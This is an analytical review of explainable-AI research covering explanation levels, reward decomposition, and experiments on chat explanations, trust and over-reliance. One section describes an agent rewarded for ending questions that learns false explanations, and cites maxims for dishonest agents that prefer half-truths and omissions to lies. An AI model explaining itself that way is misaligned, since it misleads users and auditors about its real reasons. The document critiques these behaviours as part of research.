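To answer at every level, an agent needs all four components of the Broad-XAI design: perception, a model of its own motives, a model of other actors and a behaviour model. Dazeley and colleagues call the model of its own motives the Merkwelt model, after a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. The table shows which influence each level describes:

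| Influence | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception on behaviour | Zero-order | The car turns because it detects a bend in the road |
| Own motives on behaviour | First-order | It keeps right because it intends to take the next exit |
| Model of an actor on behaviour | Second-order | It slows down because a pedestrian seems about to cross |
| Model of an actor on own motives | Nth-order | It switches to a safety goal because someone is about to enter its path |

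The last example comes from their paper, but it doesn't fit their definition of an Nth-order explanation, which concerns what other people expect of the agent. A car can avoid a collision without modelling what the pedestrian expects. The only difference from the row above is that the prediction changes the car's goal, which then changes its behaviour. Two cars could therefore slow down for the same pedestrian but require explanations at different levels, only because their engineers had arranged the software differently.

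Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz call their causal chain for reinforcement learning agents the Causal XRL Framework (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). An explanation can cover the whole chain or only part of it. Someone with scratched hands can say only that they tripped, or can explain that they are clumsy, feared an injury and put out their hands to break the fall. A robot that arrives late could report only that a wheel slipped, or could add that the slip made it switch to a more cautious goal.

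The framework classifies explanations of events as second-order because an agent may need to predict what other actors will do. This makes sense when a pedestrian steps into the road, but hardly when a wheel slips, since a wheel has no mental state to model.

A more practical difficulty is that many reinforcement learning agents have no model of their surroundings. They learn which action scores best in each situation without learning where it leads. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz compare this to acquiring a habit instead of a goal. Such an agent can report that turning left scores highest, but that tells a user very little. Cruz and colleagues found that the agent can also report its probability of success, which it either learns during training or estimates from its stored scores.

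Nobody had built the complete framework by 2021. Of the systems Dazeley and colleagues identified, the closest was by Neerincx and colleagues, who covered the two lowest levels and measured how users responded to the explanations.

### Calculating the reason for a detour

A program can compute a first-order explanation if it keeps its objectives separate. Take the robot that goes the long way round a room because a vase stands on the direct route. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10 points, each step costs 1 and breaking the vase costs 20. The short route takes 4 steps and has a 20% chance of breaking the vase. The long route takes 6 steps and carries no risk. The expected values are

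$$V_{\text{short}}=10-4-0.2\times 20=2,\qquad V_{\text{long}}=10-6=4$$

so the robot takes the long route. To find out why, the program sets the cost of the vase to zero and repeats the calculation:

$$V'_{\text{short}}=10-4=6,\qquad V'_{\text{long}}=10-6=4$$

The short route now scores highest, so the vase objective explains the detour. The robot can report that it took two extra steps to avoid an expected loss of 4 points.

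The same figures show what would have changed the decision. If $p$ is the chance of breaking the vase, the short route is better when

$$6-20p>4,\quad\text{that is, when } p<0.1$$

An owner who knows that the vase is glued to its stand can see that the robot's estimate of 20% is far too high. Because the explanation accurately reports what the robot estimated, the owner can correct the error. They might also reasonably trust the robot's judgement a little less.

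As with the delivery robot and its two routes, the calculation works only if the robot stores separate scores, as it does in reward decomposition.

### Explanations that aim to please

Now suppose that the robot also learns how to explain itself, and that its designers reward it when people stop asking questions. It will choose the explanation

$$e^{*}=\arg\max_{e}\;P(\text{no further questions}\mid e)$$

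This formula has no term for truth. If 60% of people are satisfied when the robot tells them about the vase, and 90% when it says it wanted to give them more room, the robot will learn to give the second explanation, even though it is false.

Dazeley and colleagues describe their own conversational cycle as utility-driven at its core. They warn that a system whose reward depends on pleasing its user will learn to give explanations that put the user's satisfaction ahead of the truth. Using quiescence as the reward leads to this even if nobody intends it.

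Some organisations will intend their agents to deceive. A company's negotiating agent, for example, may need to hide its real objective from a customer. Dazeley and colleagues cite Sakama and colleagues' maxims for dishonest agents, under which an agent should not lie if bullshit will do, should not bullshit if withholding information will do, and should do none of these if a half-truth is enough. An agent that followed these maxims would be hard to catch, because a customer who checked its statements one by one might find them all true.

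A short explanation can also mislead by accident. The cycle depends on the conversational rule that a speaker should say no more than the listener needs, which encourages omissions. "The car detected a bicycle and expected it to stay in the next lane" is a true and concise account of part of the Tempe car's approach. But it omits the braking delay and the fact that Volvo's emergency braking was disabled, so a listener could easily conclude that the only problem was a bad prediction.

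As a remedy, Dazeley and colleagues want meta-explanations to be available on request, outside the normal conversation. An honest one from the robot above would be "I chose this explanation because people usually stop asking questions after hearing it." That would expose the problem, though it wouldn't tell anyone about the vase. An owner who has already accepted the explanation has no reason to ask for a meta-explanation, so it would mostly help auditors and people who were already suspicious.

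Dazeley and colleagues doubt that organisations with deceptive agents will provide meta-explanations. They want governments to require these explanations, but note that some governments may be unwilling to disclose such details about their own systems.

A more direct safeguard would be to let the robot choose only among explanations that its stored values support. The conversation could then influence which reason a person hears, but not whether it is true. The robot could still mislead people by omission.

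In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that timing, tone, the system's persona and the memory of earlier exchanges help determine whether an explanation works, and that researchers should study the whole conversation instead of a single output. They support this with three scenarios and no experiment, but the scenarios are useful for thinking about quiescence.

In one, a man called David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, so it prioritised family-friendly parks. David is satisfied. He can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or whether the assistant assembled a plausible reason afterwards. (Whether language models report their real reasoning is a research question of its own.)

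In another, Margaret, a 72-year-old woman, asks her health app what she said that worried it. The app responds with her fatigue frequency, average blood pressure and medication adherence score. She reads this twice and doesn't mention it at her next medical appointment. She has stopped asking questions because the answer confused her, whereas David stopped because he was persuaded. An agent that could see Margaret's face might detect this difference, as the 2021 cycle requires, but an app that receives only text would have to guess.

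In the third scenario, a student named Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, her AI tutor gives the same correct explanation of how to isolate the variable, but her difficulty is that she misreads which term to isolate first. Dazeley and colleagues' cycle would at least give her a different, lower-level answer on the second attempt, though that answer might not address her misunderstanding. A human tutor would probably ask her what she thought had gone wrong.

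### Experiments with chat assistants

Researchers who test conversational XAI usually test something simpler than the cycle. They make existing explanation methods available through a chat window and compare the result with a dashboard or a page of text. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with static explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language. In early studies, people with chat interfaces also answered questions about a model faster, and scored higher on understanding and trust, than people with static ones.

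He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* whether chat also helps people decide when to follow an AI. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, described by 11 features such as income and credit history. They decided on each one alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

One group saw the AI's advice without explanations. A second group had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including the importance of each feature and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the AI's prediction. A third group used the same methods through a chat window with buttons. A fourth had a version of this chat that also compared the explanations with the features the participant considered most important. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on the language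 model GPT-4, which used the five methods as tools.

The two middle columns of results measure appropriate reliance in cases where the participant and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| Group | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
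| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat with buttons and comparison | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse on average than the AI alone. Explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more. In all four groups that received them, participants were significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group did worst, and significantly worse than the dashboard group, even though it spent nearly twice as long on the study. Only the group with the basic button chat was significantly better than the group without explanations at switching to correct advice.

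The paper's abstract reports that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the main tests give this little support. Neither button chat differed significantly from the dashboard in understanding or trust. Compared with no explanations, explanations raised one of three trust scores, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations at identifying the features that most influenced the AI.

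He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. That would fit the results, though the experiment did not isolate this cause. The GPT-4 result should be read with caution because the researchers added that group after registering their study plan, and each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. But the drop from 57% to 11% is large, and the dashboard and button chats moved people in the same direction.

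*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which even incorrect explanations increased people's trust in conversational systems and their confidence in themselves. A robot trained to produce quiescence could exploit this tendency.

People can do better than the AI under other conditions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a readable model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high wind. All participants saw graphs of how each feature affected the prediction. One group could also ask a language-model assistant about the graphs, and the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. After practising with feedback,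 both groups made new predictions without the assistant or the fixed answers.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. The model's average error was 120.56, so both groups clearly improved on it. But the researchers had told participants that the model was imperfect, and the practice rounds showed them where it failed. The study had no group without assistance, so the improvement may have come more from that feedback than from any explanation. Kruschel and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and report that participants made only modest use of the available help. They do not expect a larger sample to change the result much, though 42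 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from chat.

Chat may still help people find the right explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant and a dashboard that both explained the same heart disease model with the same methods. Using the chat, four of the five participants correctly identified the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. In a similar task on the dashboard, all five instead gave the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed the two kinds of information side by side. With only five participants, this is an observation about a particular design. All three participants whom the researchers interviewed wanted a tool that combined chat and dashboard.

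The assistant's language model translates a question into a request to an explanation program, and fixed templates display the output. Because the model never receives the results, it can't replace an unwelcome one with a more agreeable but false explanation. It can still make the wrong request. In a test of 343 conversational turns, the language model used in the study handled 87% correctly, but only 2 of the 15 in which a request conflicted with the earlier conversation.

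One participant who was asked to describe the model that made the heart disease predictions instead described the language model behind the chat. Someone who confuses the two models may judge a medical prediction by how well the chatbot writes.

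## Experiments on explanation, trust and acceptance, 2008 to 2026

An experiment has to measure trust and acceptance separately to test whether explanation affects trust and whether trust affects acceptance. In a 2008 experiment that did this, using a program that recommended paintings, explanations increased one kind of acceptance but not trust.

### An art recommender that gave reasons

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust*, tested a program that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users gave artworks one to three stars, and the program looked for other works that shared an artist, theme or period with the ones they liked. One version gave no reasons. Another had a "why?" link under each recommendation, which opened a list of the properties the work shared with those the user had rated highly. A third showed, as a percentage, the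 program's confidence that the user would be interested.

Each participant chose six works for a short talk about their own taste in art. Cramer and colleagues measured acceptance of the recommendations by counting how many of the six the program had recommended. They measured acceptance of the program itself by offering an imaginary free print from another part of the collection. Participants could look through a catalogue for two minutes or let the program pick three works for them to choose from. Trust was measured as the average response to ten statements such as "I can depend on the system".

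| Measure | No reasons (22 people) | "Why?" link (19 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six (median) | 1 | 2 | .013 |
| People who preferred the program to the catalogue | 11 | 10 | Not significant |
| Trust on a scale of 1 to 7 (median) | 4.2 | 4.7 | .224 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large in the expected direction if the link had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. The link led people to take more recommendations, but it didn't significantly increase their trust or their willingness to give the program another task. The percentages had no significant effect on any of these measures. One participant liked a work that the program was 8% sure about and disliked one it was 27% sure about.

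People who trusted the program more were also more likely to let it choose the print (a correlation of 0.45), which gives some support to the link from trust to acceptance. But in interviews people said they trusted the program and would still rather choose for themselves. Their decision seemed to depend less on how competent or understandable the program was than on whether they could find an acceptable work in the catalogue in the time available, since people who don't feel overwhelmed by the choice have little need for a program to narrow it down.

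The result in favour of the link may be slightly overstated. Cramer and colleagues analysed 60 of the 82 participants and left out anyone in the second group who had never used the link. This removed people with little interest in explanations from one group but not from the other. The stakes were also low, since a bad recommendation wastes only a glance and people can see immediately whether they like a painting. Cramer and colleagues suggest that explanations might matter more to trust where mistakes are more serious and harder to spot.

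The link did help people describe more accurately how the program worked. But among the 21 people whose descriptions the researchers scored, there was practically no correlation (0.005) between how well they thought they understood the program and how accurately they described it. A questionnaire that asks users whether they now understand a system could therefore be misleading.

A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), found that users' opinions of the program's competence were related to its actual competence only in the version with reasons. This is close to what Jacovi and Miller want from an explanation, but average trust may not show it. If the reasons raise one user's opinion of a program that serves her well and lower the opinion of another user whom it serves badly, the average may not change.

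### Three levels of explanation in a self-driving car

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested whether trust rises with the level of explanation. They recruited 340 American drivers online and showed them six simulated drives in which an automated car did something unexpected. In one, the car stopped abruptly, and a pedestrian then crossed from behind a bus. The explanations followed the three levels of situation awareness that Sanneman and Shah had adapted for explainable AI, and each level included the ones below it:

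- Level 1: "Running pedestrian detected"
- Level 2 added: "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"
- Level 3 added: "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"

At each level, one group only read the explanations and another also heard a synthetic voice. A seventh group received no explanations. The video stopped partway through each drive, and participants answered one question for each level of awareness. They could score up to 18 points over six drives. They then watched the rest of the video and rated their trust in the car.

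Trust was significantly higher at level 2 than at level 1 (p = .036), at level 3 (p = .047) or without explanations (p = .011). Trust at levels 1 and 3 was not significantly higher than without explanations. The voice made no significant difference to trust.

The effect was small. The level of explanation was associated with about 3% of the variation in trust scores (eta squared = .029). Two of the three p values were close to the usual limit of .05, so the peak at level 2 might not appear if the experiment were repeated. The safer conclusion is that the highest level did not produce the most trust.

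People given explanations of any level scored clearly higher on situation awareness than people given none, but the three levels did not differ significantly. The level 2 group therefore trusted the car more without showing greater awareness than the other two explanation groups. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that someone who reads that a pedestrian intends to cross can work out the danger alone, so level 3 adds little.

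The trust questionnaire may also have contributed, because one of its six statements was "The situation was risky". A caption showing a 90% risk of hitting someone could well lower the score on that item, even for a viewer who thought the car was handling the situation perfectly.

People also reported a higher mental workload with level 2 explanations than with level 1 explanations (p = .018) or none (p = .009). Those who only read the explanations were less satisfied with level 3 than with either of the others, but adding the voice made level 3 more satisfying. No single level produced the most trust, the least effort and the highest satisfaction.

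Avetisyan and colleagues mention the Tempe crash as an example of what happens when a driver isn't aware of the road. Their participants, however, watched clips of 30 to 45 seconds and had nothing else to do. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, so she might not have seen a caption on a screen. The car's actions in the videos were also justified each time. Without a faulty car for comparison, the experiment can't show whether level 2 explanations helped people decide when to trust a car or just made them trust it more.

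### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues used the same three levels of awareness to study people who have to work with a machine, unlike car passengers, who mostly watch. Their robot was a software character in the building game Minecraft. It collected and crafted materials while a person built a house.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game under three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase describing the robot's current decision, and a diagram of the decision tree it used to choose its actions. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes to ask questions. Neither explanation helped people perceive what was going on, probably because they could already see both players' screens. Both helped them understand the robot's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict the robot's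 next action. Unlike in the driving experiment, a richer explanation led to a higher level of awareness. The tree gave viewers rules they could not easily have worked out from the screen.

The second experiment tested whether this awareness was useful. Thirty people each built the house with the robot three times, as fast as they could: once without explanations, once with the short phrase and once with the tree. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how quickly they had built it alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than without explanations, but the tree did not help them. Experts were significantly slower with explanations. Paleja and colleagues suspect that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, and so wasted time reading.

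People nevertheless considered the robot with the decision tree more intelligent than the one without explanations, and a better teammate. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the researchers had programmed all three in the same way. People also trusted the robot with the tree significantly more, but only among those who saw a reduced display without the robot's guesses about what they were doing. The tree didn't help either group build faster.

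The researchers divided participants into novices and experts after noticing a pattern in the data, and both groups were small. The result for experts in particular needs to be replicated. But it is a plausible warning about higher-level explanations in fast work, where people have to read them while doing something else.

### The average of ninety studies

One experiment with paintings and another with Minecraft can't establish how explanation affects trust in general. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

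A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose in perfect step with explainability, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with explainability:

$$r^2=0.196^2\approx 0.038$$

This is about 4%. The other 96% is associated with other factors, presumably including how well the system works and what the person already thought of it. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and weak in their results. It is weak by their own scale, on which weak correlations run from 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the paper gives a slightly different figure, 0.194, but the difference has no practical effect.

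The narrow confidence interval could give the impression that any explainable system will produce a small gain in trust. It describes only the average. The studies disagreed a lot, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (a statistic called I²). They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, so the standard deviation is about 0.095. If the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, 95% of them should lie within

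$$0.196\pm 1.96\times 0.095\approx 0.01\ \text{to}\ 0.38$$

A study of a new system could therefore find almost no relationship or a moderate one, and the average is little help in predicting which.

A correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. For example, people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favorably. The analysis doesn't separate trust in good systems from trust in bad ones either, so an explanation that made people believe a faulty model would count as a success.

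The analysis is also limited as evidence for the layered frameworks because only five of its 90 studies used explanations with several levels. Those levels were for users with different amounts of expertise. The average correlation comes almost entirely from ordinary explanations such as dashboards, charts and short texts. The analysis gives no separate figure for the five studies, so it can't show whether adding levels increases trust.

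### Why more trust may be no gain

Even a large increase in trust might not lead to better decisions. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Explanations can reduce one while increasing the other.

Suppose an AI advises a user on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right on 80. At first the user sees only the advice and follows it in 78 cases. After the designers add explanations, the user follows it in 94.

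| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 16 |
| Total followed | 78 | 94 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. If the user follows $R$ pieces of right advice and $W$ of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, the number of correct decisions is

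$$C=R+(20-W)$$

This gives 70 + 12 = 82 without explanations and 78 + 4 = 82 with them. The explanations led the user to follow eight more pieces of right advice and eight more of wrong advice, which cancel out. A study that measured reliance would report a rise from 78% to 94%, and users might well say they trusted the AI more.

The user now accepts 80% of the AI's mistakes instead of 40%. If following wrong advice does more damage than rejecting right advice, the explanations make things worse. Suppose the user loses 2 points for following wrong advice and 1 point for rejecting right advice. The total loss is then 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 points without explanations and 2 + 2 × 16 = 34 points with them.

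Real experiments have produced a similar pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but people's accuracy did not change meaningfully. Without explanations, they followed correct predictions noticeably more often than incorrect ones. The explanations narrowed this gap, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The GPT-4 chat group in the loan experiment by He and colleagues had the same problem to a greater degree.

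Confidence can also rise when accuracy does not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose. The researchers told them that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time. If it did as well on these questions, participants would have done far better by always accepting its answer. The more confident they were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to switch to it when it differed from their own, which can be a mistake when the AI is the better judge.

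*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can help people decide when to delegate a task, provided the explanations show where the model's reasoning differs from their own.

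### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided explanations act partly as persuasion, an obvious remedy is to give both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

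There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second saw the full reasoning text the model had produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
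| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Seeing only the argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the argument for it, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

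Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that two-sided explanations are the only kind that improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning led to just as many correct judgements as the two-sided explanations, and it increased acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. The summary also improved both figures slightly. They also state that explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) in the group that saw both sides.

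With 25 people in each group, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The two-sided format still looks promising, especially where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. It also changes the purpose of an explanation, because an argument against the answer gives the user something to check rather than an account of how the model reached it.

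People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations described the model. In 83% of cases, people said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, even though a model that had not produced the answer wrote that argument. They said the same of the full reasoning in 56.5% of cases.

### Placebo explanations

People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a justification, even one that conveys no information. A placebic explanation is a justification of this kind given by a machine. For example, "We recommend this meal because our algorithm selected it for you" has the form of a reason but would fit any meal the system recommended.

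As in drug trials, placebos help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation at all. If a real explanation increases trust by 1 point compared with no explanation, and a placebo increases it by 0.9, the content of the real explanation accounts for at most a small part of the effect. Without a placebo group, researchers would attribute the whole effect to the content.

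*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), by Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, compared real explanations, placebo explanations and no explanation in a laboratory study of a program that gave nutrition advice. Placebo explanations led to similar levels of trust as real ones. But the study had only 30 participants across the three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

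Other experiments show that bad explanations can backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then estimate its accuracy. People significantly underestimated it when the explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some participants "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. Fewer of them followed the AI, and participants generally preferred their own intuition.

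*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews similarly mixed evidence. One study found that placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, placebo explanations increased trust when people thought a human had provided them, but not when they thought a machine had. The effect probably depends on whether people notice that the explanation is empty. They have little reason to look closely at a nutrition tip, but they can see the problem when an image classifier highlights the wrong part of a photograph. A useful model can also give strange-looking explanations, so this scepticism may lead people to reject good advice.

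Performance tests separate real explanations from placebos more clearly than questions about trust do. *Beyond Satisfaction* followed an earlier chess-puzzle study by the same researchers, in which people did significantly better on tests after receiving explanations they could act on than after receiving placebos.

### Explanations that people can check

In the two studies reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often paid little attention to the content of the explanations, especially when the AI agreed with what they already thought. This limits how far explanations can help people catch errors. Misleading suggestions easily persuaded people with no previous knowledge of AI to give up a correct first choice. People with experience of AI were more sceptical and less willing to change their minds, which would protect them from bad advice but probably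 also lead them to reject some good advice.

Reading an explanation can take the place of looking at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of software that makes recommendations about nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust and willingness to follow the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted recommendations or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. The researchers interpret this to mean that the explanation had replaced checking, and they compare it to a placebo effect.

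People can be good at spotting false explanations when checking is easy. In the driving study *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, 20 people read a model's answers to questions about traffic scenes. Some questions were misleading, such as one about a right turn when the car was going straight ahead, and the model had answered them incorrectly. Participants could see the scenes and rejected 97 of 100 such answers. Seventeen of the 20 also said that incorrect explanations would make them feel less safe. But passengers can react this way only to errors they notice, and people often missed errors in the exam problems, where they couldn't check the answers.

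According to research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. That would account for much of this pattern. A heat map on an X-ray might direct a radiologist to a spot she can examine in seconds. A long argument about a physics problem may take as much effort to check as the problem takes to solve, so most people will take it on trust or ignore it.

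Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. For example, the program might withhold the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. The same paper reports that such designs have reduced over-reliance, but have often been less usable and less satisfying. A hospital that chose whichever of two programs its staff preferred could therefore end up with the one that leads to more mistakes.

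## Layers for different audiences, and explanations written by language models, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the early surveys of XAI, two frameworks from 2025 start with the people who receive explanations and order the explanations by audience. In both, the top layer is meant to increase trust, and both need a way to turn technical results into plain language. A language model can now do this in seconds, but its explanation may not match the technical result.

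### Three levels for three audiences

No single explanation suits everyone who deals with an AI system, argue Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*. They propose three levels, each of which uses the output of the levels below it:

| Level | Main audience | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithmic and domain-based | Developers and researchers | Readable models such as decision trees; feature scores and heat maps; typical and contrasting examples; vocabulary from the field of application |
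| 2. Human-centred | Domain experts, such as doctors and bankers | Interfaces that let people ask questions, change inputs and send corrections back to the system |
| 3. Social | End users and the wider public | Conversations in plain language, written by a language model; citizen juries and public audits |

On the scale of Bello and colleagues, a higher level means a wider audience with less technical knowledge. The levels of Dazeley and colleagues do not match this scale neatly. Bello and colleagues place zero-order explanations at level 1 and cite Broad-XAI as an approach to level 2, so their scale does not separate an agent's own goals from its view of other people.

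They illustrate the framework with three invented loan refusals, using the language model GPT-4 to write the dialogue. In the first, a black-box model refuses an applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and debts of $10,000. The bank's system then runs SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features. SHAP assigns −0.35 to the credit score, −0.25 to income, −0.15 to debt and +0.10 to length of employment.

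When the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, GPT-4's reply is that the credit score counted most against the application, followed by income and debt, and that employment helped too little to make up for them. This matches the scores. The applicant then asks what would happen with a higher income. According to the reply, the contribution of income would probably improve and might be close to zero or positive at around $50,000, but the outcome would still depend on the other factors. The reply also includes an offer to run a simulation.

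The four scores don't support the figure of $50,000, because they describe the applicant at $28,000 and nobody had run the model at any other income. The simulation would have been the right way to answer the question.

Bello and colleagues assign the SHAP scores to level 1, the applicant's own reading of them to level 2 and the GPT-4 dialogue to level 3. These assignments only loosely fit their definitions, in which level 2 involves interaction, mainly with experts, and level 3 involves public oversight. A private conversation between a bank and its customer has no such oversight. The other two cases, which use a decision tree and a comparison with typical applicants, also cover all three levels, so the levels don't help a bank choose between the three approaches.

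Bello and colleagues did not test the framework with users. They call it a conceptual foundation that needs empirical validation, and they list studies with different groups of users as future work. They argue that trustworthy AI needs layered explanations, but they have not yet shown this empirically.

### A top layer that persuades

The other framework, from *A Multi-Layered Research Framework for Human-Centered AI* (De Silva, Halloluwa and Vyas, 2025), makes persuasion an explicit goal. Its foundation layer produces a prediction and a basic explanation, its human-centred layer adapts the explanation to the user, and its final layer is called "Persuasive Explanation & Feedback Loop".

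Their main example is a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the first layer, a neural network gives a probability, such as 85%, and Grad-CAM marks the regions that influenced it. In the second layer, a doctor can click on a region, choose a simple or detailed explanation, and read, for example, that the model found a hazy opacity in the lower left lung. In the third layer, the doctor accepts, changes or rejects the prediction, and the system learns from the response.

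De Silva and colleagues list increased trust and adoption among the framework's benefits. They say in the abstract that it was evaluated in healthcare, finance and software development, but in the sections on those fields they discuss earlier work and possible uses. They report no user study and call for large ones in their conclusion.

They don't define "persuasive". It may just mean clear and relevant to the doctor, which would be harmless. If it means making the doctor more likely to agree, the effect on appropriate reliance depends on whether persuasion works better for right answers than for wrong ones. The system can't reliably ensure this, because it can't detect which of its answers are wrong.

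Suppose the AI is right on 85 of 100 X-rays, and persuasion raises doctors' acceptance rate by ten percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. On average, they accept 8.5 more right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones. If each X-ray has only two possible answers, they make seven more correct decisions. So persuasion can improve total accuracy when the AI is good and doctors reject too many of its answers. But it also makes doctors worse at catching the AI's errors, and catching those errors is a large part of why they are involved.

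Persuasion can also interfere with the feedback loop. If doctors overrule 60 of every 100 wrong readings, the system gets 60 useful corrections. If persuasive explanations reduce this to 40, the system loses 20 corrections and may treat those errors as confirmed diagnoses. Persuasion might also stop doctors from overruling correct readings, which would improve the feedback. A hospital could find out which effect is larger by testing explanations on X-rays with a known diagnosis. A system that learns only from whether doctors accept its readings can't tell which effect is larger, and it has the same incentive as an agent rewarded for quiescence.

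### From feature scores to sentences

The sentence about the hazy opacity contains more information than the heat map. Grad-CAM marks a region but doesn't identify anything in it, so the words "hazy opacity" have to come from another source. A written explanation can also add information to numbers, as a calculation with SHAP shows.

SHAP starts from a reference, such as an average or typical applicant, and replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values one feature at a time. Because the effect of each replacement depends on what has already changed, SHAP averages over every possible order. For feature $i$ in a set of features $F$, the score is

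$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

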